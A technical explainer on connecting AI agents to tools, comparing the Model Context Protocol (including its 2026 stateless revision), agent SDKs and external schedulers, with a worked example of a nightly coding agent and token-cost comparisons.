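# Connecting AI models to tools and code execution: the Model Context Protocol, agent SDKs and external schedulers compared

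## How a model uses tools, and what has to surround it

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, the software around it carries out the action and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the work is done or something stops it. These agents search codebases, run programs, query databases and send messages. The model can't do any of this alone. It takes text as input and produces text as output, as *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) notes.

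The rest is ordinary software, which engineers can put in several places. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for how AI applications find and call tools that separate servers offer. Agent SDKs are code libraries, often from the companies that make the models, that already include the loop. External schedulers start jobs at a set time or after some event and track whether they finish. They include continuous integration (CI) services, which run scripted jobs when code changes, and durable workflow engines, which record each completed step of a program so that it can resume after a crash. One system may well use all three, so a team has to decide which one handles each duty.

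A software team might have an agent work on its code every night. The team's tests are small programs that check whether the main code behaves as it should. The agent starts at two in the morning and works while the whole team is asleep. It finds a test that fails, edits the code and runs the tests again. If they pass, it opens a pull request (a proposed change that a colleague reviews before it joins the main code) and posts a message in the team's chat.

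### One cycle of the loop

Before the model produces any output, the harness (the software that runs the agent's loop) assembles a prompt. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the prompt for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It contains general instructions, a list of tools, a note on which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask first, the current working directory, and then the user's request. Each ordinary tool on the list has a name, a short description and a schema, which formally specifies the arguments the tool accepts. Codex's shell tool, which runs commands on the computer, accepts a command, a working directory and a time limit, but requires only the command. The prompt does not include the tool's code, so the model works from the description and the schema.

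From this text the model generates more text. Sometimes that is a message to the user, and the turn ends. Otherwise it is a tool call, a structured request that named software be run with given arguments. For the nightly agent it might look like this, where `pytest` is a common program for running tests:

`{"name": "shell", "arguments": {"command": "pytest tests/billing"}}`

At this point no test has run. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, describes tool use as a contract between application and model, and writes in *How tool use works*, "The model never runs anything on its own." In *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a survey of agent design, Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026) likewise treat a call as a proposal that the harness has to validate, dispatch and, where necessary, reject or repair. A permission check can go between the proposal and its execution.

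Models produce usable calls partly because their makers train them to. Anthropic publishes its own schemas for common operations such as shell commands and file edits, and optimised Claude on thousands of successful runs that used them. It reports that Claude calls these tools more reliably than a developer's own equivalents, and recovers from errors better when using them. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* states that developers now train leading models with specific harnesses in the loop, so the harness partly determines how the agent behaves. A team that changes harnesses should therefore expect the agent to behave somewhat differently, even with the same model.

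Next the harness runs the command and captures its output. Suppose one test fails because an invoice total is a cent too high. The harness labels the output with the identifier of the call that produced it, adds both to the conversation and queries the model again. The model now has the error message and may call for the file that computes totals. An edit, another test run, the pull request and the chat message follow, each requiring another pass through the loop. This example is short; Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn.

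Anthropic runs some tools, such as web search and code execution, on its own servers. When a developer enables one of these tools, Anthropic runs the calls in a separate loop, and the developer's application usually receives them only after they have finished. If the model reaches the loop's iteration limit, the application receives an unfinished turn and must send the conversation back for the work to continue.

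Codex keeps no conversation on OpenAI's servers between requests, so the harness stores the history of the night's work, which serves as the agent's memory, and sends all of it with every request. The total amount of text sent therefore grows with the square of the number of steps. If each step adds *t* tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write), then *n* steps send *t* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens in all. A hundred steps of 2,000 tokens each end in a prompt of 200,000 tokens, but the harness will have sent about ten million in total. With caching, the provider can reuse its earlier computation when a new prompt begins with exactly the text of the old one. The computation needed to run the model then grows only in proportion to the length of the conversation.

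Caching does not increase the context window, the number of tokens a model can take into account at once, including both input and output. When a Codex conversation passes a set length, the harness compacts it by replacing the history with a shorter list. This list includes an encrypted item that OpenAI's servers can use but the developer cannot read. The conversation in the harness therefore serves as working memory but is a poor record of an overnight run. By morning, the exact output of the first failing test may be lost unless something else saved a copy.

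The loop ends when the model stops requesting tools, whether or not the task has succeeded. In Anthropic's version, it also ends when the output reaches its length limit or the model refuses. The model's closing message, such as "I fixed the rounding error and opened a pull request", is generated text and may be wrong, so the test output and the pull request itself are better evidence of what was done.

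### The duties around the model

The loop alone takes very little software. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of eleven agent systems, most of them coding agents. The smallest, Mini-SWE-Agent, needs about a hundred lines: a loop, one tool that runs shell commands, a list of messages, and limits on cost and steps. Its results on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real bug reports, fall in the same range as those of systems a thousand times larger, though the figures come from different models and dates. Barbaste and colleagues interpret the larger systems as adding safety, recovery, cost management and room for extension, which are most of what a team needs before it can run an agent unattended overnight.

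Researchers divide the harness in different ways. Barbaste and colleagues count seven subsystems, while Guo and colleagues count six responsibilities. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) argues that a harness must have a loop and some management of context, since test results and tool output soon compete for space in the model's context window. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) has a longer list that includes replay, recovery and budget control. None of these lists includes starting a run at a scheduled time. They describe what happens after someone gives the agent a task, so an unattended agent also needs something to give it the task.

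Operating the nightly agent involves seven duties: connecting to tools, running the loop, isolating code, keeping state, starting and retrying runs, granting permission, and keeping records.

Connection is the easiest part to separate from the others. The agent has to reach the code host and the team's chat, and eight of the eleven systems that Barbaste and colleagues examined support MCP for such connections. Developers can also use a ready-made loop. Anthropic's *Tool runner (SDK)* describes a component that runs each tool when Claude calls it, passes back the result and manages the conversation. Anthropic advises developers to write the loop themselves when they want human approval or custom logging.

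Isolation means running the agent's commands in a sandbox, an environment cut off from the rest of the computer and, if necessary, from the network. This is useful for the tests because they execute the edited billing code, which may be wrong in ways nobody foresaw. A sandbox covers only what runs inside it. Bolin points out that Codex's sandbox covers the shell tool that Codex provides, while tools from MCP servers must enforce their own guardrails. So the nightly run could execute the tests in a sandbox but send the chat message through a server outside it. Commands can also run without a sandbox. In the hosted service that OpenAI's *Architecture* describes, OpenAI runs the harness, and the "environment" for commands and files can be a remote sandbox or the developer's own laptop.

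A written instruction, which is easy to confuse with a permission rule, works only if the model follows it. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a guide to Anthropic's coding agent, calls an instruction in a project file a preference, a permission rule a control, and a sandbox an operating-system boundary. Suppose the team does not want the agent to change the main branch of its code directly. It can say so in a file the model reads, and the model will probably comply. To avoid relying on the model's cooperation, the team can have the harness refuse the command or run the agent where no route to the main branch exists.

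State is everything a run must remember in order to continue, and responsibility for keeping it is often split. In OpenAI's hosted service, the company maintains the session, but a developer who supplies the environment must preserve any files worth keeping. Starting and retrying runs is also a problem, because a stalled agent cannot be relied on to report that it has stalled. OpenAI warns that if the developer's code for handling a tool call is unavailable, the agent can remain waiting for a result. A scheduler with a time limit would detect this. The harness can write a trace, which is a time-ordered record of model calls, tool calls and results, but if the harness never starts, there is no trace, and something outside it must log the missing run.

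| Duty | In the nightly run | Layer that usually carries it |
|---|---|---|
| Connecting to tools | Reaching the code host and the team's chat | MCP |
| Running the loop | Calling the model again after each test result | Agent SDK |
| Isolating code | Executing edited code where it can do little damage | A sandbox, which the SDK or the scheduler sets up |
| Keeping state | Holding the conversation, the edits and the pull request's number | SDK for the conversation, scheduler for completed steps |
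| Starting and retrying | Beginning at two, and again after a crash | External scheduler |
| Granting permission | Allowing a pull request, refusing a deletion | SDK rules, and the credentials people issue |
| Recording | Showing in the morning what ran and how it ended | External scheduler for the run, SDK trace for the calls within it |

A single nightly job can use all three layers. A scheduler starts a program at 2 a.m., the program uses an SDK to run the loop, and the loop reaches the code host and the chat through MCP.

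Adimulam, Gupta and Kumar (2026) give MCP a larger role in *The Orchestration of Multi-Agent Systems*, describing it as an interface that enforces access control and auditability on every outside call. Bolin's remark about guardrails suggests a more cautious view, that a common interface is a convenient place to put such checks but somebody still has to build them.

The division of work between the SDK and the scheduler can also shift. Temporal makes a durable workflow engine, and in its *Basic Agentic Loop with Claude and Tool Calling*, the loop runs inside the workflow, so the scheduling layer does the SDK's job. Each call to Claude is a separate step with a thirty-second limit. Claude Code has moved in the opposite direction and can now schedule its own future work, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*.

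### Reliability, state handling and auditability

Where these duties are placed matters more as tasks get longer. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In May 2026 it added a warning to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours, or two working days, are unreliable with its set of tasks. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. Few people will watch every step of a two-day job, so human oversight depends on the limits set beforehand and the record of what the model did.

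The layers can be compared on three measures. The first is reliability, which means that the task succeeds repeatedly. An average success rate can hide large differences between tasks. METR gives the example of an agent built on GPT-5, an older model, attempting tasks of about the length it could complete half the time. It succeeded on every attempt at roughly a third of the tasks, failed on every attempt at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A scheduler that restarts failed runs can complete some of the tasks with mixed results, but it only adds cost when the agent fails a task every time. Even an agent with a 90% chance of success each night, independent of other nights, has only about a 4% chance of getting through a thirty-night month without a failure.

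State handling lets an interrupted run continue. If the machine crashes after the agent has opened the pull request but before it has posted the message, the next attempt needs a record of the pull request, or it may open a second one. A saved conversation helps only if the harness stored it before the crash, in a place the crash did not affect.

Auditability means that an outsider can establish what was done, by whom and on whose authority. *What makes a harness a harness* lists "an auditable record of what happened" as one component of a harness, which covers what was done. Establishing who did it and on whose authority is harder. If the nightly agent works through an engineer's account, the code host will show that engineer as the author of the agent's changes, and a reviewer can't tell from even a complete list of tool calls who allowed the agent to use the account.

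## The case for a shared protocol: the Model Context Protocol

Supporters of MCP often argue that it reduces the number of connectors developers have to write. Without a common standard, connecting M applications to N tools may take M × N connectors, one for each pair. With a standard, each application needs one client and each tool needs one server, for a total of M + N programs. Five AI applications and twenty services would then need twenty-five programs instead of up to a hundred connectors. Anthropic made the same argument when it released MCP in November 2024, writing in *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024) that every new data source needed custom work, which made connected systems hard to scale.

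By this arithmetic, MCP helps a large ecosystem more than a single team. One application that uses two services needs two connectors without MCP and three programs with it, so the team with the nightly agent would gain nothing if it had to write everything itself. It gains if the companies behind the code host and the chat have already written their servers. Those companies benefit too. *The next generation of MCP* (Carey, 2026) quotes Tom Moor, head of engineering at the issue-tracking company Linear, as saying that Linear built its server once and that it works with any AI client its users bring. Carey writes for Cloudflare, which sells hosting for such servers. The formula also leaves out the work of updating servers as the standard changes.

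David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers created MCP at Anthropic. The first release included a specification, code libraries, support for local servers in the Claude Desktop application, and ready-made servers for products such as Google Drive, Slack and GitHub. In November 2025, according to its changelog (Model Context Protocol, 2025), the project adopted a formal governance structure with working groups and set support requirements for its official libraries. Anthropic has since donated MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, so that the standard would not belong to one vendor. Engineers from Hugging Face and Google lead the group that designs its transports. Soria Parra, who still works at Anthropic, remains a lead maintainer, so the company keeps a good deal of influence.

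MCP has spread quickly. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's MCP Passes 700 Million Monthly Downloads*, reports Anthropic's figure of more than 700 million downloads of the code libraries in November 2026 and puts the number a year earlier at roughly 90 million. Automated builds download the same library repeatedly, so these figures are better evidence of growth than of how many people use MCP.

### Hosts, clients and servers

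An MCP host is an AI application, such as Claude Code, that creates a separate client for each server it connects to. In the nightly run, the host is the program that contains the harness. One of its clients connects to the code host's server and another to the chat server, so the chat server does not receive messages meant for the code host. However, the model reads results from both, so text from one service can still influence a call to the other.

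A server can offer tools, resources and prompts. Tools are actions the model can request, such as opening a pull request. Resources are data the host can read, such as a file or a database record, and each has its own address. Prompts are reusable templates, such as a standard request for a code review, which a user can pick from a menu.

Clients and servers exchange messages in JSON-RPC, a simple format for asking another program to run a procedure. A request names a method, supplies parameters and carries an ID, and the response repeats the ID so that the client can match the two. The method `tools/list` returns the names, descriptions and schemas of a server's tools. The harness puts these into the prompt, as it does with its built-in tools. When the model generates a tool call, the harness translates it into a `tools/call` request, so the model doesn't need to generate JSON-RPC.

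MCP defines two standard ways to carry the messages. With stdio, the host starts the server as a program on the same machine, writes to its standard input and reads from its standard output. With Streamable HTTP, which replaced an earlier HTTP transport in March 2025, the server runs independently at a web address. The client sends each message to that address as a separate HTTP POST. The server responds with a single JSON object or a stream of events, which can report progress before delivering the result.

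MCP does little beyond this. According to Model Context Protocol's architecture overview, the standard does not dictate how applications use language models or manage the context they receive. The design principles in the specification (Model Context Protocol, 2026) leave complex orchestration to the host so that servers are very easy to build.

### One tool call in two versions of the protocol

The maintainers published the fifth version of the specification on 28 July 2026 and named it, as usual, after a date. It changed the basic pattern of communication. Suppose the nightly agent wants to tell the team that the tests pass. Under the previous version, 2025-11-25, its client begins by introducing itself to the chat server. (The examples leave out routine HTTP headers.)

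```
POST /mcp

{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "method": "initialize", "id": 1,
 "params": {"clientInfo": {"name": "nightly-agent", "version": "2.1"},
            "capabilities": {},
            "protocolVersion": "2025-11-25"}}
```

The server replies with its own version and capabilities, and may add a header such as `Mcp-Session-Id: 7f3c-22b9`. The client sends a short `notifications/initialized` message to complete the handshake. Only then can it call the tool:

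```
POST /mcp
Mcp-Session-Id: 7f3c-22b9
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2025-11-25

{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "method": "tools/call", "id": 2,
 "params": {"name": "post_message",
            "arguments": {"channel": "billing",
                          "text": "Tests pass again"}}}
```

Under the 2026-07-28 version, the client sends a single request:

```
POST /mcp
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: post_message
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28

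{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "method": "tools/call", "id": 1,
 "params": {"name": "post_message",
            "arguments": {"channel": "billing",
                          "text": "Tests pass again"},
            "_meta": {
              "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo":
                {"name": "nightly-agent", "version": "2.1"},
              "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {},
              "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28"}}}
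```

The `_meta` object now carries the protocol version, the client's identity and the optional features the client supports, which the handshake used to establish once. If the server does not support that version, it returns an error listing the versions it does support. A client can call `server/discover` to get a server's capabilities beforehand. Every server has to offer this method, but calling it is optional.

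The two new headers, `Mcp-Method` and `Mcp-Name`, repeat information from the body so that a gateway (a server that checks or directs traffic on its way to other servers) can read it without parsing the JSON. The team could have its gateway block every call to a tool that deletes branches. Someone could try to evade this rule by putting a harmless name in the header and the forbidden one in the body. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) therefore requires the server to reject any request in which these headers don't match the body. A server's developer can also mark individual arguments, such as a database's region, for copying into headers so that a load balancer can send the call to the right place.

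Sessions caused trouble because a busy remote server is usually many copies of one program behind a load balancer, which distributes requests among them. Suppose the chat company runs three copies and the handshake reaches copy A. If A keeps the session in its own memory, copies B and C will have no record of it. The operator can use sticky routing, in which the load balancer sends every request from that session to A, but the session is lost if A crashes. Or all three copies can look up sessions in a shared store, which adds a database to the path of every call. Carey notes that operators had to preserve active sessions when they added or removed copies, and that for each new deployment they had to wait for sessions to finish or move them elsewhere.

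Traffic was also a problem. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Stateless* (2026), a talk by two of the maintainers, cites measurements showing that a single tool call could generate over a hundred protocol messages at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and more than 2,500 MCP servers.

Not every server had these problems. As Vaswani (2026) explains in *Migrate Sessions to Stateless Requests with MCP 2026-07-28*, the old version required the handshake but let each server decide whether to issue a session ID. Hugging Face first deployed its servers without sessions. In February 2026, Cloudflare began running a server in an unofficial stateless mode, and that server went on to handle billions of tool calls. Operators could already avoid sticky routing by giving up the features that depended on sessions.

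A stronger argument for removing sessions altogether is that clients used them inconsistently. *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026), the proposal that removed them, reports that ChatGPT opened a new session for every tool call. Most desktop applications opened one at launch and kept it until they closed, while web applications typically opened one per page load. Almost no client resumed a session after a disconnection. If a shopping server stored a basket in the session, a ChatGPT user would lose the basket before adding a second item, and a desktop user would find the same basket in every conversation. The server's developer could not control which happened.

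### What replaced the session

Alexander lists five things that depended on the session. The new version gives each of them another home.

| What the session held | Where it goes in the 2026-07-28 version |
|---|---|
| Protocol version and capabilities | `_meta` in every request |
| Application data, such as a shopping basket | An identifier that the server returns and the model passes back |
| A question to the user that awaits an answer | The reply and retry of a Multi Round-Trip Request |
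| Lists of tools, resources and prompts | Lists that no longer depend on the connection, with an expiry time |
| Subscriptions to changes | A separate `subscriptions/listen` request |

**Explicit handles.** A handle is an identifier for something the server has stored. For example, a shopping server might offer a tool called `create_basket`, which returns a `basket_id` such as `bsk_a1b2c3`. The model then passes this ID as an ordinary argument to `add_item` or `checkout`. MCP has no special message or data type for handles, so the ID is a plain string in both the result and the later call.

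Many servers already worked like this. On GitHub's server, the tool that creates a pull request returns its number, which other tools use to update or merge it. Handles also allow more combinations than sessions did. Alexander describes an agent that delegates shopping research to several subagents, which should all add to one basket but each need their own web browser. If they share a session, they interfere with one another's browsing, and if they have separate sessions, they fill separate baskets. With handles, the main agent gives them all the same `basket_id`, and each creates its own `browser_id`.

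Alexander also advises developers on designing handles. They should state in the tool's description how long the stored object lasts, because the model can read the description but not the server's website. If the basket has expired, the error message should include this, so that the model creates another. Handles end up in chat logs and prompts, so a server with user accounts should check on every call that the caller is allowed to use the object. A server without accounts can't check this, and anyone who has the ID can use the object, so its IDs need to be long, random and short-lived.

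Handles can help a run recover once the client has received them, since any harness that saves the conversation also saves the handles in it. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the official changelog, notes that the new version dropped the ability to resume a broken response stream. If the connection fails during a call, the client has to send the call again as a new request. Suppose the code host opens the nightly agent's pull request, but the connection fails before the client receives its number. The client has no handle, and repeating the call may open a second pull request unless the server recognises the duplicate.

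**Multi Round-Trip Requests.** Some tools need to ask the user a question before they can finish, which MCP calls elicitation. In the old version, the server sent its question over a stream it held open. The client answered in a separate HTTP request, which the load balancer might deliver to a different copy of the server. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's account of the talk, this is why major providers had not shipped elicitation.

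In the new version, the server asks by returning a result. The release-candidate announcement by Model Context Protocol (2026) uses the deletion of three files as an example:

1. The client calls the deletion tool.
2. The server deletes nothing yet. It returns a result of type `input_required`, which contains the question "Delete 3 files?" and a string named `requestState`.
3. The client obtains an answer. It sends the original call again with a new request ID, the answer and an exact copy of the string.
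4. Any copy of the server can now read the string, see which files the question was about, and finish the work.

The string in the example, `eyJzdGVwIjoxLCJmaWxlcyI6WyJhIiwiYiIsImMiXX0=`, is unencrypted base64 text that decodes to `{"step":1,"files":["a","b","c"]}`, so a malicious client could replace the file names. Under the rules in the Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests*, a server has to treat the returned string as if an attacker controlled it. If the string affects what the server does or which data it touches, the server also has to protect it, for example with a code that only someone with the server's secret key can compute. A real deletion tool would need this protection, which the simplified example lacks.

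The same rules recommend that the protected string identify the user and the original request, and that it expire soon. A client could still send a valid string twice before it expires. Simple retries need no memory on the server, but a server that must act only once, for instance when it redeems a voucher, has to keep a record of the strings it has accepted.

Supabase, a database company that runs its MCP server without sessions, plans to use these confirmations before creating a project that costs money or running a query that would delete data. A summary of Smith (2026), in *MCP Servers Now Carry Their Own Playbooks*, describes the feature as a way to require human approval before risky actions. Whether it does so depends on the host, because the server receives an answer from the client and cannot verify whether a person gave it. When a request arrives at three in the morning, the nightly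 agent's harness could wake an engineer, refuse all deletions or approve everything automatically. A team that needs a person to approve deletions has to enforce this in the harness or withhold the agent's permission to delete.

Suppose the code host needs forty minutes to run the team's full test suite. Few connections can stay open that long. The Tasks extension, an optional addition to the core protocol, lets the server answer the tool call with a task ID and continue working. Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* requires the server to store the task durably before sending the ID, so the client never receives an ID for a task the server might lose.

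The client then calls `tasks/get` at intervals the server suggests. Each reply gives a status: working, waiting for input, completed, failed or cancelled. When the task has finished, the reply includes the result that the original call would have returned. If the server needs more input, the client sends it with `tasks/update`. The client can also ask the server to cancel the task, but the server doesn't have to comply, so the work may continue.

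If the client has declared support for tasks, the server determines which calls become tasks. An experimental version of Tasks in the 2025-11-25 specification included a method for listing all tasks. The maintainers removed it because, without sessions, a server could not safely identify which tasks belonged to which client. A client that crashes without saving a task ID therefore cannot retrieve it from the server. The remote job survives the crash, but the harness or the scheduler has to store the ID somewhere safe so that the result can be collected.

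**Cacheable lists.** Under the old version, a server could change its list of tools during a session. A database server might offer only `connect_database` at first and add `query` once the connection was open. Clients couldn't identify the servers that did this, so they had to fetch every list again in each new session. An agent with thirty subagents and six servers might request 180 lists, even if none ever changed. Now the list cannot depend on the connection, so the agent can fetch six lists and share them with its subagents. The database server instead offers `query` from the start and requires a `connection_id` as an argument.

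Each list comes with a lifetime in milliseconds and a label showing whether different users may share a cached copy. Servers should also return their tools in the same order every time, because a reordered list near the start of the prompt would prevent the model provider's own caching from working. Caching doesn't shorten the list, so the tool descriptions still take up room in the context window.

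### The end of Sampling and the place of the model loop

The July 2026 version also deprecated several older features, meaning they still work but new software should not adopt them. One of these, sampling, let a server request a completion from the host's model through the client. For example, a chat server without its own model could send a long discussion to the client and get a summary back. noze's *MCP 2026-07-28* explains that sampling was attractive because the server's developer didn't need a contract with a model provider or an API key, and didn't pay for tokens.

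Few clients ever supported sampling. Van Gent (2026), in *Deprecate Roots, Sampling, and Logging*, attributes this partly to the work involved. A proper implementation needed human approval, a way to choose among models, security checks and, after a later addition, support for a loop in which the model could call tools. Sampling also let a server send text of its choice to the host's model, which created opportunities for prompt injection and extracting private data. Van Gent recommends that servers call a model provider directly instead.

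Roots had a similar history. It let the client tell a server which folders to work in, but it didn't stop the server from accessing others. Few clients or servers used it. Developers can instead pass a folder as an ordinary argument or set it in the server's configuration. The maintainers deprecated MCP's own logging messages at the same time, in favour of established logging tools.

Sampling with tool use would have let a server run a small agent loop on the host's model, but the maintainers have now abandoned that plan. A server that needs a language model must supply its own model, API key and agent loop, while the host handles only the tool call and its result. This fits the claim that MCP is a connection layer and that the loop belongs in an SDK or the developer's own code. The evidence for that claim is mostly low adoption, which shows that client developers didn't think the feature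 was worth building, but doesn't rule out that it could have worked.

The change also moves some of the risk. The host no longer has to run a stranger's prompts on its own model. But if the chat server now uses its own model provider to summarise a discussion, the text goes to a company that the host's owner may not have chosen, and the host's trace will not contain those model calls.

Servers can now also affect the loop by supplying skills, which are folders of written instructions, sometimes with supporting files, for a certain kind of work. Anthropic released a test version of this feature, Skills over MCP, in Claude and Claude Code on 24 November 2026. Anthropic's *MCP servers can now ship skills, run tasks, and more with Claude* (2026) explains that the company added it because a tool's description covers what the tool does, but not how to combine several tools for a particular job.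 Shopify, for example, supplies skills for designing and updating an online shop. Claude loads a skill only when it needs it, which limits the space that skills take up in the context window. Anthropic made Tasks and elicitation generally available in Claude on the same day.

Cornelißen (2026), in *MCP-Server liefern jetzt eigene Skills mit*, explains that a client finds skills with `skills/list` and `skills/get`, then reads their files like any other resource. Each skill has a manifest that lists the size and checksum of every file. A checksum is a short value computed from a file's contents, and it changes if the file does. Approval applies to one exact manifest, so altered instructions should need fresh approval. This safeguard is important because skills update along with the server, which Anthropic presents as an advantage. Still, a matching checksum shows only that the instructions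 are the ones somebody approved. Whoever approves them has to read them carefully, because they come from an outside company and the model is meant to follow them.

The host still runs the model and decides which calls to allow. But a server that supplies a skill can suggest the whole order of the work, which goes well beyond the simple connector Anthropic described in 2024.

### Objections to the new design

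*MCP is going stateless, and the upgrade breaks in both directions* (2026) objects that clients supporting only the new version of MCP cannot talk to servers supporting only the old one, and vice versa. Developers therefore have to support both versions for a time, which is a real drawback for anyone who chose MCP in order to write one connector.

The maintainers have responded with a policy that keeps every deprecated feature in the specification for at least twelve months. Sampling and Roots, for example, will remain until at least July 2027. The policy does not help with sessions, which the maintainers removed from the new version outright, but software that handles both versions does. Carey reports that Cloudflare's library accepts new requests and the simpler kind of old ones at the same address, so most existing clients can reconnect without changes. Servers that depend on sessions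 can run the old and new versions side by side until the old sessions end. According to Model Context Protocol's *Multi-Round-Trip Results*, the official Ruby library translates the new type of question into the old one for older clients and stops after eight rounds.

It is harder to judge whether the standard will now stay stable. According to the release-candidate announcement, breaking changes are not meant to become the norm, but the earlier record is not reassuring. According to the Model Context Protocol's proposal for the new policy, the maintainers added batching of JSON-RPC messages in March 2025 and removed it in June, with no warning period. Under the current rules, new features can start as optional extensions, and a proposal for the core cannot become final until the project has a test for it. These rules make another sudden reversal less likely, but they date only from this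 release.

Another objection is that state still exists, but developers now have to manage it themselves and the model has to carry the identifiers. A model might copy an ID wrongly, or lose it when the harness compacts the conversation. Alexander replies that models already handle file paths, web addresses and pull request numbers reliably, and that a model that has lost the ID of a basket has probably lost track of its contents too. The first reply is plausible, though the proposal includes no measurements to support it. The second is less reassuring for an unattended run, because under the old design the server would still have had a record of which basket belonged to the session. A harness can keep important IDs outside the conversation, and a server can offer a tool that lists what the user has created.

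Another problem is that a model may never call the tool that deletes a basket it no longer needs. Alexander answers that sessions were no better, since clients ended them at arbitrary moments or not at all, and that servers already relied on expiry times.

The promise that any copy of a server can handle any request also has limits. A basket can sit in a shared database, but a running web browser exists on one machine, and calls that use its `browser_id` still have to reach that machine. To bring back sticky routing for only the tools that need it, a developer can have the client copy the `browser_id` into one of the new headers and let the load balancer route by it.

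Polling is the main complaint about long jobs. A client that checks a forty-minute test run every thirty seconds sends eighty requests, nearly all of which return the same status. This adds little overhead if the client software does the checking, but a lot if the model has to request each check, because every pass through the loop sends the conversation again. Servers can already push status updates to a client that keeps a `subscriptions/listen` stream open, but that brings back the long-lived connection that Tasks were supposed to avoid.

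The maintainers acknowledged the problem in August 2026. *The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) lists server-initiated events among its priorities, so that clients no longer have to poll for results. These events could take the form of webhooks, which are HTTP requests that a server sends to an address the client gave it earlier. The maintainers also want to develop Tasks until it can join the core specification, and to let servers identify agents that run without a user present.

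A webhook needs a running program to receive it. If the nightly agent's process has exited by the time the tests finish, some other service has to accept the event, find the saved task ID and restart the agent. MCP would then provide the notification that the job was done, but an external scheduler would still have to act on it.

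## Tool calls one at a time, or code that calls the tools

MCP specifies how a tool call reaches a server, but not how a model should express the actions to take. So far the nightly agent has made typed calls one at a time, reading each result before choosing the next step. It could also write a short program that calls several tools and prints a summary. Or it could skip MCP and work in a shell, running the command-line programs developers use.

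Separate calls suit work in which each result changes the plan. The nightly agent can't decide which file to open until it has read the error from the failing test, so a program written beforehand would help very little. Separate calls also limit the agent to the tools on its list, and the developer doesn't have to provide a place to run model-written code. If the agent asks to delete one named branch, the harness can check that request against a rule or show it to a person, but a forty-line program that might delete branches is much harder to judge.

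### The cost of definitions and results

The main complaint about separate calls is that they fill the context window, first with tool definitions and then with results. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* reports that, as of November 2025, the definitions for the GitHub MCP server's 35 tools took up about 26,000 tokens and those for Slack's 11 tools about 21,000. If the nightly agent's team used both servers, the definitions would add about 47,000 tokens to its prompt before it started work, though it needs only a few of the 46 tools. Anthropic had seen definitions take up 134,000 tokens in its own work.

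Long tool lists also cause mistakes. According to Anthropic's *Tool search tool*, Claude chooses tools less accurately once it has more than 30 to 50 available. GitHub found that giving its Copilot agent too many built-in tools lowered its performance by two to five percentage points in offline benchmarks.

Results are a problem when one tool's output is another tool's input. Suppose an agent has to copy a design document of 50,000 tokens from a document store to an issue tracker. It has 100 tools with definitions of 300 tokens each, which is a fair average, since Anthropic's *Tool search* estimates 10,000 to 20,000 tokens for 50 tools. With separate calls, the work takes three passes through the model:

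1. The model reads 30,000 tokens of definitions and calls the tool that fetches the document.
2. It reads the definitions and the document, 80,000 tokens in all. It then calls the issue tracker's tool, and has to write out the whole document again as an argument.
3. It reads the definitions, the document and its own copy, 130,000 tokens, and reports that it has finished.

The harness has sent 240,000 tokens and the model has generated 50,000. If the model writes a program instead, three lines are enough:

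```python
doc = await get_document({"id": "spec-114"})
await attach_file({"issue": "BILL-27", "text": doc})
print("Attached", len(doc), "characters")
```

The program passes the document from one tool to the other and returns only the printed line to the model. The table compares this with tool search, which loads tool definitions only when the model looks for them. The search tool is assumed to take 500 tokens and find five tools, and the user's request and other short messages are left out. The costs use GPT‑5.4's launch prices from March 2026, as given in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.4*: $2.50 per million tokens for new input, $0.25 for cached input and $15 for output.

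| Method | Passes | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate calls, all definitions loaded | 3 | 240,000 | 50,000 | $1.10 |
| Separate calls with tool search | 4 | 156,500 | 50,000 | $1.02 |
| A program, all definitions loaded | 2 | 60,000 | about 300 | $0.09 |
| A program with tool search | 3 | 4,500 | about 300 | $0.01 |

Tool search saves only eight cents here because caching makes the repeated definitions cheap. Generating the copy accounts for 75 cents of the $1.10. Models can also introduce errors when they copy long documents.

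This example is close to the worst case for separate calls. If the issue tracker could fetch the document itself from a link, the agent would need only one short call. Anthropic's *Building agents that reach production systems with MCP* (2026) recommends tools that do a whole job like this, such as creating an issue from a chat thread. But somebody has to build each such tool, after foreseeing that users will want to combine the two services, which brings back some of the pairwise work that MCP was supposed to remove.

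### Loading definitions on demand

With tool search, the developer marks most tools as deferred. In Anthropic's version, the model's context initially contains a search tool and perhaps three to five tools that the agent uses all the time. The model searches the names and descriptions of the others by keyword or text pattern, and the API adds the full definitions of the matches to the context, up to five by default. The application still sends every definition with every request, because the search runs on Anthropic's servers.

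OpenAI's *Tool search* describes a slightly different arrangement, in which the model starts with the name and description of each MCP server and loads that server's tools when it needs them. OpenAI adds the new definitions at the end of the context, which keeps the cache valid. If a developer defers single functions instead of whole servers, the functions' names and descriptions stay in the context, so deferring them saves fewer tokens.

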